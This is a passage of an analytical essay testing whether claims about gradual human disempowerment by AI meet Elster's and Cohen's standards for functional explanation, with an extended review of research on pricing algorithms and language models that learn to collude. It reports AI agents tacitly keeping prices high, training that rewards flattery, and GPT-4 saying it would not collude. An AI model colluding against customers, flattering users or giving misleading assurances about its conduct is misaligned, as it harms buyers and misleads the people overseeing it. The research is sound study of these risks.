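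Governments also depend on people. They tax people's earnings and recruit them as officials, soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues cited the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence made states more responsive to their subjects. They suggested that universal schooling and wider political rights could be understood as responses to this dependence. If AI supplied the revenue and staffed the police, governments would be under less pressure to respond to their subjects.

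The claim about schooling resembles the one that Elster criticised, with the state in place of the employers, and needs the same care. Rulers may have opened schools because they wanted skilled workers and loyal soldiers, which would be an intentional explanation. Or states with schools may have won wars against states without them, which would be selection. Or parents who could vote may have demanded them. The forecast depends on which explanation is right. Rulers who wanted workers might close schools that no longer produced useful ones, but schools that voters demanded could last as long as votes still counted.

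Kulveit and colleagues cite as evidence rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and untaxed citizens take less part in politics. This is the kind of comparison that Cohen asked for. However, oil states differ from others in many ways besides their revenue. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil money may thus help rulers who have never shared power to keep it, without leading established democracies to abandon democracy. Some of the richest AI economies may well be established democracies.

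In the paper's most extreme scenario, states become self-serving and start "optimizing for their own persistence and power". A state could more plausibly have such a goal in the full sense than a market could, since it has a cabinet, a budget and procedures for revising its plans. But the paper mainly describes how a government that no longer needs its citizens becomes free to neglect them. Removing that restraint does not explain why the government would use its freedom to entrench itself.

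One obvious explanation is that rulers want to stay in office, in which case the people holding power are easy to name. Another is competition between states, which Kulveit and colleagues expected to push governments to hand defence and economic planning to AI. But there are only about two hundred states, and they seldom destroy one another, so selection among them is weak. Fear of falling behind is a more likely reason for governments to adopt AI, and that explanation again relies on intentions.

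The paper's account of policing contains a better feedback loop. If a government's AI can predict and break up protests, citizens lose one of the main ways they could make the government give up that AI. The suburbs' ban on apartment buildings lasted in much the same way. The loop would explain why automated policing lasted, but not why a government introduced it. It would work even if officials had bought the system only to reduce burglary.

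Kulveit and colleagues also described loops that connect the economy with the state. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend part of the profit on lobbying for rules that let them replace more. Lobbying leaves records, so historians could check this as they have checked the tobacco industry's campaigns. The remedy of supporting everyone out of taxes on AI companies may bring its own danger, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking the share of national output that AI produces and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These figures could show whether people's influence was declining, but not, by themselves, why.

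### Whether good advice would prevent the loss of control

Critics of the paper thought people in charge would not let this happen to themselves. Presidents, directors and large shareholders would ask AI advisers where a new way of running things would lead. If honest and capable advisers warned that it would end with nobody in control, they would choose something else. They would not need goodwill or treaties to do this, only a desire to keep their own power.

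Defenders of the paper replied that leaders have less freedom than this assumes, because a chief executive already spends much of the day serving the company's need to grow, and receives money and status in return. They also asked whom the adviser would work for. They imagined one that correctly warns a citizen that the country is drifting out of human control and needs a reformed government, but refuses to explain how to bring that about because doing so might break the law. The citizen would then be unable to act on the warning.

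In one of the defenders' examples, two teams each ask an AI to make them as powerful as possible within a week, and the second team adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. The defenders expected that if only the stronger team survived, it would be the one that set no condition. The critics questioned the rule that only one could survive. They also doubted that the condition would weaken the second team much, since its AI could gather resources just as fast and let its owners decide later how to use them. As with the disagreement about board meetings, the answer depends on how much time the condition takes.

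In the other example, a company has $10,000 a month to spend. It can employ one person for $5,000 and five AI workers for the other $5,000, or ten AI workers for the full amount. If a person does as much as one AI worker, investors will prefer the company with ten workers to the one with six. This is a good reason to expect people to lose their jobs, but it doesn't show that people would lose control, because the investors may be people, and the investors would own what the ten AI workers produced.

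The critics accepted that everyone might be out of work before long, and that most people would have little cause for comfort. They estimated that feeding everyone on earth costs about 1 per cent of the world's output, which those in control could easily afford in a much richer economy. But that future has identifiable rulers. Someone owns the AI companies, commands the police and decides how much everyone else gets. Citizens could say whose power they wanted to limit, so Elster's complaint about oppression without oppressors would not apply. For nobody to hold power in an AI-run state, those in control would have to lose it too, and the paper's argument for that is weaker. Competition gives them a reason to hand over decisions, but they also have a strong reason to keep the right to take decisions back.

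### A model that makes capital an agent

Carissimo and Korecki (2024), in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, went further than Critch and called capital itself a "historical agential system" that pursues the growth of quantified value. They noted that most people want to protect the environment and avoid wars, yet capital keeps growing in ways that undermine both aims, and concluded from such cases that capital develops something like a will of its own, which can't be explained by its parts. This doesn't follow, because in the wage game the two firms' separate wills fully explain a result that neither wants.

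Their model uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns to choose actions that bring rewards. Each unit of capital gives whoever controls it certain observations and actions. A share in a mine, for example, brings reports on the ore and a vote on digging deeper. The model divides all capital among agents, which may be people, companies or nations. Each agent tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, counting a reward *t* years ahead at γ<sup>*t*</sup> of its value, where γ lies between 0 and 1. An owner whose γ is 0.9 values £100 in ten years' time at about £35 today, while one whose γ is 0.5 values it at about 10 pence. Only the more patient owner has much reason to protect the health of workers he will need in ten years.

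Carissimo and Korecki assume in their model that an agent of capital aims to accumulate, so the model can't be evidence that it does. A defender could support the assumption with facts about firms, many of which do pursue profit. Those facts would show that individual owners or companies pursue an end in the fullest sense, but not that capital itself does.

The model gives no such goal to capital as a whole, which it represents as the combined behaviour of all the separate agents. In the wage game, two agents who each controlled one firm would pay low wages, whereas one agent controlling both would pay high ones. Carissimo and Korecki wrote that dividing capital finely can reduce the extent of agency and dividing it coarsely can increase it. By that reasoning, all capital together would pursue accumulation as a single agent only if one owner controlled it.

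Carissimo and Korecki also argued that AI can be an agent of capital. A video platform's recommendation system uses data about its users to choose whatever will keep them watching, and the platform sells their attention to advertisers. In their view, capital is itself artificially intelligent to the extent that its agents decide by calculation instead of by unquantifiable values. This may be a useful way of saying that markets process more information than any trader could, but it doesn't give the market a purpose, as they accepted. They compared prices with chatbot text, which readers find meaningful but which Carissimo and Korecki thought had no intention behind it. They held that one can't attribute intent to capital where optimisation drives it.

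### Delegation that leads to more delegation

Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) specified a feedback loop more exactly than the others did. Policy myopia is governments' tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow, hidden dangers. Sahoo argued that AI systems that select news to hold attention would make this worse. Officials would rush from one emergency to the next, hand more decisions to AI because it is faster, and lose the skill to judge those decisions, which would lead them to hand over still more.

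In the model, people's capacity to question AI decisions changes each year according to this rule:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − δ × share of decisions delegated − α)

The term α applies only in years when officials leave their capacity unused. Sahoo set δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. If a ministry delegates half its decisions and its staff keep practising, its capacity falls by 4 per cent a year, to 44 per cent of the original after 20 years. If it delegates everything and the staff stop practising, 2 per cent is left by then. In the model's second equation, delegation rises as capacity falls, which reduces capacity further.

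Sahoo concluded that institutions with enough capacity at the start can keep delegation in check, while weaker ones gradually delegate everything. The first equation doesn't support the claim about stronger institutions. Nothing in it can raise capacity, so capacity shrinks in every year when a ministry delegates anything. A strong ministry would decline more slowly, but it could stop the decline only by delegating nothing. Real ministries can recruit and train people, and a model that included this might give a different answer.

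The rates are uncertain as well. Sahoo took them from research on topics such as outsourcing and the loss of practised skills, and says some of that research measured losses of 10 to 15 per cent a month in people who relied on AI. At 10 per cent a month, a skill would fall by 72 per cent in a year, far more than the model's yearly rate. Sahoo's simulations reach the point of no return after about 18 years, or about 25 if people have formal ways of contesting AI decisions. Because these dates depend on the chosen rates, they can't confirm them. A researcher could test the loop itself by following offices that delegated different amounts of work and recording how often their staff challenged an AI recommendation and how often they were right.

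Even if the loop is real, it doesn't meet Elster's conditions for a functional explanation, because the effect is a loss of skill, which helps nobody in Sahoo's account. Delegation would persist in the same way that a debt grows when someone borrows to pay the interest. That is an ordinary causal explanation, and a good one if the facts support it, but it gives no reason to say that the system seeks to exclude people.

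By contrast, *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) analyses an incentive to weaken human control that belongs to a single agent with a settled goal. In an AI-run market, that incentive could operate only through particular AI systems.

### How the claims fare

The table shows whether each claim meets Elster's standard, which requires a feedback loop from an unnoticed benefit to the behavior that produces it, and Cohen's, which requires enough comparable cases to support a consequence law. A claim that meets neither standard fails as a functional explanation but may still be a good causal or intentional one.

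| Claim | Practice | Effect | Beneficiary | Feedback loop named | By Elster's standard | By Cohen's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch: competition automates firms | Handing decisions to AI | Faster production | Each firm that automates | Automated firms outgrow the rest | Passes where the gain goes unnoticed; intentional where managers foresee it | Testable now, by comparing tasks and industries |
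| Critch: the production web excludes people | Running firms without checks by people | More output, and harm to people | Each firm in the short run; the web as a whole has no rivals | None for the web as a whole | Fails as a functional explanation; the boards' dilemma is a possible microfoundation | No cases yet |
| Kulveit and colleagues: states serve the people they depend on | Schools and political rights | Taxes, skilled workers and willing soldiers | The state and its rulers | Rulers' response to dependence, or success against other states | Intentional if rulers planned it; passes only if selection or unnoticed learning kept the practice | Some support from oil states, which differ in other ways |
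| Kulveit and colleagues: AI-run states pursue their own persistence | Automated policing and neglect of citizens | Fewer successful protests | The government in office | Policing prevents the protests that could end it | Passes for the survival of automated policing if officials don't foresee this effect; incomplete for the rest | No cases of AI-run states |
| Carissimo and Korecki: capital pursues accumulation | Putting capital to its most profitable use | More capital | Each owner | Capital yields more capital | Intentional for each owner; fails for capital as a whole | The model assumes the goal and offers no comparisons |
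| Sahoo: delegation to AI perpetuates itself | Delegating decisions | Loss of human skill | Nobody | Less skill leads to more delegation | Complete loop but no benefit, so causal and not functional | No law about benefits to support; the loop is testable office by office |

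## When the individuals in the system are AI agents

Elster's explanations end with individuals who have beliefs and desires. An explanation of cloth prices in 1850 can stop at mill owners who wanted profit and expected their rivals to undercut them. In an AI-run market such as Critch's production web, the same kind of explanation would lead to programs that set prices. It could stop there if the programs also have beliefs and desires.

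An explanation could stop at the program if the program has an aim and chooses means to it, as an agent does on List's definition. "The program kept its price up because it expected a price war" would then be a microfoundation of the usual kind. Otherwise the explanation has to go on to whatever made the program respond as it does, usually its training. Often one needs both, because an aim can explain today's price and training can explain the aim. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has asked companies to look for both after serious incidents. Upbringing shapes what people want too, but a historian can't bring up a mill owner again under different conditions. Engineers can retrain a program with one thing changed, so an explanation that stops at its aims may ignore the best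 evidence about it.

### Training as a feedback loop

Developers often train a program by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the program so that it more often does what scored well. A habit acquired this way persists because of an effect it had, a good score. This is the reinforcement that Van Parijs relied on, except that a fixed rule, rather than a person, connects the practice with its good result.

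Suppose that two petrol stations let software set their prices. Each program learns from its own station's profits, and both settle into the habit of not undercutting each other. In the terms of Elster's test, the practice is this restraint, the effect is extra profit, and the beneficiaries are the stations' owners. The habit passes the test so far, because the programs' engineers wanted profit but need not have intended it to come from restraint, and the owners may see good profits every month without knowing why.

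The feedback condition is harder to meet. Elster required the loop to pass through the beneficiary, but here it passes through a number in the program, and the owner doesn't have to do anything. The profit could even be imaginary, as it is when engineers train a program in a simulated market before selling it. If one counts the program as part of the business, the loop is complete, but a higher score still may not bring a benefit. For example, developers usually finish training a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, by adjusting it to give answers that people like. If people like a flattering answer as much as a correct one, training will strengthen the flattery, even though it doesn't help them.

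The loop doesn't select for benefits to the wider system either. The petrol stations gain from restraint, but their customers lose, including any taxi firms and hauliers among them, so the benefit to capital as a whole can't be what sustains the habit. Competition between firms has the same limit, because it can't select a practice for benefiting the whole system when that system has no rivals. Training could overcome this limit. A developer could simulate a thousand small economies, score each by its total output, and strengthen whatever the programs did in the most productive ones. Their habits would then exist because they benefited a whole economy. But the developer would have chosen that score, so the purpose the habits served would be the developer's.

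### What the pricing simulations found

Before language models could set prices, economists studied simpler pricing programs. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms sold similar products and each left its price to a program. The programs used Q-learning, which fills in a table of estimates. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so its table had 225 rows, one for each pair of previous prices, and 15 columns, one for each price it could charge next. Each of the 3,375 cells held an estimate of the present and future profit from charging that price after that pair. Each period's profit counted for 95 per cent as much as the same profit one period earlier.

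At first the programs chose prices at random. As time passed they experimented less and more often chose the price with the highest estimate in its row. After each period, a program updated the estimate for the price it had just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + 0.95 × best estimate in the next row)

The weight α, which was 0.15 in the main example, determines how quickly new results displace old ones. Nobody told the programs how many customers would buy at each price or that restraint might be profitable, and they couldn't communicate with each other.

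If the two firms competed as textbooks predict, each would charge about 1.47 for a product that cost 1 to make, and earn 0.22 a period. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.34 from each. Calvano and colleagues measured how far the programs had moved from the competitive profit (0 per cent) towards the monopoly profit (100 per cent). They ran each of 10,000 combinations of settings 1,000 times, and the averages lay between 70 and 90 per cent. In the main example, the figure was 85 per cent with two firms, so each earned 0.32, which is 44 per cent more than under competition. The figure was 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

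High prices alone didn't show that the programs had colluded. Economists usually reserve that word for cases where each firm keeps its price high because its rivals would otherwise punish it by cutting theirs. So the researchers waited until the programs had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. More than 95 per cent of the forced cuts were unprofitable, and on average they cost the program that made them 3 or 4 per cent of its discounted profits.

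Punishment can teach the programs restraint. Suppose, in rounded figures, that both charge a high price and each earns 0.32 a period. If each period counts for 95 per cent of the one before, that income is worth 6.40 in total. A program that cut its price would earn 0.36 for one period.

| Choice | Profit now | Value of what follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the price | 0.32 | 0.95 × 6.40 = 6.08 | 6.40 |
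| Cut it, and the rival doesn't respond | 0.36 | 0.95 × 6.40 = 6.08 | 6.44 |
| Cut it, and a price war follows | 0.36 | 0.95 × 6.12 = 5.81 | 6.17 |

A program that experiments enough will learn to cut its price if the rival doesn't respond to cuts, and to leave the price alone if cuts lead to a price war.

Two checks supported this account. When the researchers made the programs give much less weight to future profits, so that a later price war hardly affected their choices, the profit figure fell from over 80 per cent to 16. Programs with no memory, which can't respond to a price cut, also made only modest gains. Much of the remaining gain came from the limited list of prices, which alone could account for about 12 per cent.

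### A function or an accident

Other economists found programs that charged high prices without punishing rivals for price cuts. Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated programs that used batteries to store and trade electricity, and concluded that apparent collusion could come from too little experimenting. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices even among programs that had no memory or counted only current profit. Such programs have no reason to avoid cutting prices, since a cut would raise their profit immediately and they either can't respond to a rival's cut or don't count later profits.

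Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, traced the difference to how the programs experimented. They simulated two firms selling identical products, which cost 1 to make, to buyers who would pay up to 2. When programs without memory experimented at random, as in the 2020 simulations, they nearly always ended up charging about 1.07, the lowest price on their list that was above cost. In another version, the programs started with profit estimates that were far too high for every price. A program tried a price, earned less than it had estimated, lowered the estimate and moved on to another price, until its estimates matched its actual profits. These programs settled on prices well above cost, although either could have taken the whole market by charging slightly less.

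A program could miss such an opportunity. Suppose it tries a price of 1.20 when its rival is charging 1.10. It sells nothing, so it lowers its estimate of the profit from charging 1.20. Later the rival raises its price to 1.60. A price of 1.20 would now win every customer, but a program that has stopped experimenting won't try it again.

Calvano and colleagues called high prices genuine collusion if the programs keep them up because cuts bring retaliation, and spurious collusion if the programs have merely missed a chance to earn more. In genuine collusion, a program leaves its price alone because cuts have lowered its profits. The effect of restraint explains the restraint, so this is a functional explanation. In spurious collusion, the firms also profit from each other's restraint, but that profit doesn't explain it. Someone who saw only the prices and profits couldn't tell the two cases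 apart. Studies of German petrol stations and Amazon sellers found evidence that pricing programs may raise prices, but such studies typically can't identify the mechanism.

Even in genuine collusion, the word "punish" is misleading if it implies that a program cuts its price after a rival's cut in order to deter the next one. The value in the table for that response includes only the profits that follow from that point on. The rival's reluctance to cut again makes a return to high prices more valuable, whether the program responded to the last cut or ignored it. Deterrence therefore helps explain why the rival holds its price, but it gives the program no special reason to punish.

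Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, doubted that the programs of 2020 had systematically learned to collude. They reduced the list of prices to two so that they could work out which pairs of strategies reward restraint and punish price cuts. In their simulations, a substantial share of the high prices did not come from such pairs. They also showed that non-collusive strategies can produce the same fall and recovery in prices after a forced cut.

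The 2020 simulations offer some evidence against the simplest alternative, that prices just drift back after a disturbance. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which simple drift wouldn't produce. But later work by Epivent and Lambin found that the programs also lower their prices when a rival raises its price, which is odd if the price cuts are meant to discourage undercutting. Calvano and colleagues agreed that this was puzzling but replied that it was still collusion, because some textbook strategies also punish any departure from the agreed price.

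The critics' objection about time matters more in practice. At a typical setting, the programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle, but at the rate they discount future profit, a pound earned 100 periods ahead is worth only about 0.6 pence. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concluded that Q-learning learns to collude only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective, and that the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried did better. The firms would also have to adopt the same program with the same settings at the same moment, which suggests that they had agreed to do so. In that case, the high prices would have an intentional explanation.

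Firms could avoid the wait by training the programs in a simulated market first, as Calvano and colleagues suggested. The objection that other rules may do better than Q-learning is harder to answer. Calvano and colleagues had argued that firms would soon drop any program that grossly failed to make the most of its opportunities. If other rules do better, this selection among programs would remove Q-learning before it had led anyone to show restraint.

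### Language models that avoid price wars

Firms can now use language models, which don't have to learn a market from scratch. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested them in nearly the same market that Calvano and colleagues used. Before each of 300 periods, a model received its cost, both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. It then wrote new plans and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise the user's long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

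In one set of experiments, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, set prices for two competing firms. It was given one of two sets of instructions that differed by a few lines. One repeated that the model shouldn't do anything to undermine profits, and the other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Both firms' prices rose above the competitive level with either set, but the instructions that emphasized profit led to higher prices, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

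The models' notes contained a possible reason. Out of 88,419 sentences of plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But a written reason may not be what causes a model's choice, so the researchers tested it. They returned to early periods of earlier runs, replaced the model's notes with a single sentence, such as a warning that drastic price cuts might start a price war, and let the model choose its price again. Across 3,024 trials, prices were about 0.04 higher on average than in the original runs, in a market where the monopoly price was about 0.93 above cost. With sentences about undercutting the competitor instead, prices were lower by about the same amount. Erasing the notes can't explain both results, because the researchers erased them in both experiments.

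The effect is small, and fewer than three sentences in a thousand mentioned price wars, so fear of them is probably only part of the explanation. The prices give this explanation some further support. Under the instructions that emphasised profit, a change in the competitor's price was followed by a change about 10 per cent as large in the model's own price in the next period, compared with about 2 per cent under the other instructions.

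A Q-learning program in genuine collusion holds its price because past cuts have lost it money, so the explanation resembles the one for the fox's fur. GPT-4, by contrast, had not been trained on the profits of these two firms. It held its price partly because it had predicted a price war in its plans, and a prediction can have that effect even if no price war ever happens. This looks more like an intentional explanation than a functional one, though the two overlap somewhat because the model also had information on which of its recent prices had earned the most.

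GPT-4's inclination to avoid price wars must come partly from its training, but Fish and colleagues couldn't say from which part, because researchers can't yet reliably trace a model's behavior to particular documents it learned from. Fish and colleagues thought that writing about antitrust cases might have taught models how firms keep prices high. If so, more cases would lead to more such writing, and perhaps to more collusion by later models. Even if this feedback loop existed, it wouldn't justify saying that antitrust cases exist because they help firms collude.

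In February 2026, Fish and colleagues updated their experiments with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and found that their main results still held. Their models could communicate only through prices. In an experiment Andon Labs published in 2026, language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Economists are now also studying how to reduce the collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), for example, begins from the experiments by Fish and colleagues. Opinions still differ about how serious the danger is. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites one work on the fragility of collusion between AI agents and another arguing that such agents should need certification before they make market decisions.

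The question is becoming practical. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools that use generative AI. A merchant worried about breaking the law might ask the model whether it would collude. When the researchers asked GPT-4 this in October 2024, it answered that it would not.

### How steady the agents' aims are

For an explanation to stop at an AI agent's desires, the agent should pursue them fairly consistently. If it pursued an aim in one situation and dropped it in a similar one, an observer would have little basis for explaining its behavior by that aim.

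Everitt and colleagues tested for this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They defined goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities to pursue the goal it is given, which separates lack of effort from lack of skill. Suppose a model finds the cheapest supplier nine times out of ten when that is its only task, and calculates the best selling price nine times out of ten when given the cost. If the two kinds of error are independent, it should get both right about 81 times in 100 when it runs a shop. If it succeeds only 50 times, it isn't fully using its abilities. They tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four kinds of task and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

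These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. Combining two skills may also be a skill in itself, so a shortfall doesn't necessarily show a lack of motivation. A manager who is good at buying and selling can still run a shop badly even though he wants it to succeed.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether an agent stays on course when its surroundings change. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard, and with tasks that required reaching one goal in order to reach another. But irrelevant features that looked like goals affected what it did. The researchers also examined the agent's internal activity for information about its goal, because it isn't always possible to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent lacks a goal or lacks the ability to reach it.

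A person can be distracted by a shop window on the way to the station and still want to catch the train, so distraction doesn't show that an agent has no desires. But it does limit what those desires explain. The two sets of pricing instructions gave GPT-4 the same top priority, long-run profit. When the researchers asked the models that had received the profit-minded instructions whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, they consistently agreed that it does. The models still charged different prices, despite having the same stated goal and the same belief about customers. "It wanted profit" therefore doesn't explain why one pair of models earned nearly as much as a monopolist and another pair earned less. The explanation also has to include the wording of the merchant's instructions.

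Elster could accept an explanation based on an AI agent's aims, even if the agent responds to wording. People do too, and he never required individuals to be perfectly rational. If an agent keeps the same aim across many situations, an investigator has a reason to end the explanation with the agent. If the aim changes when a phrase in the prompt changes, she learns more by studying the agent's instructions and training, and so the people who chose them.

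Evidence about individual motives can exist for AI agents where it is missing for capital. When METR and Redwood Research investigated a large group of cooperating AI agents in August 2026, they could read the messages the agents had exchanged (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Messages can mislead, as GPT-4's assurance about collusion did, but researchers can sometimes check them by changing a stated reason and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Fish and colleagues contrasted this with a study of human managers, which found that those who favoured undercutting rivals did charge less and fight more price wars. The managers' cognitive skills might have caused both the opinion and the low prices, and researchers could not rerun a manager's decisions with only his opinion changed.
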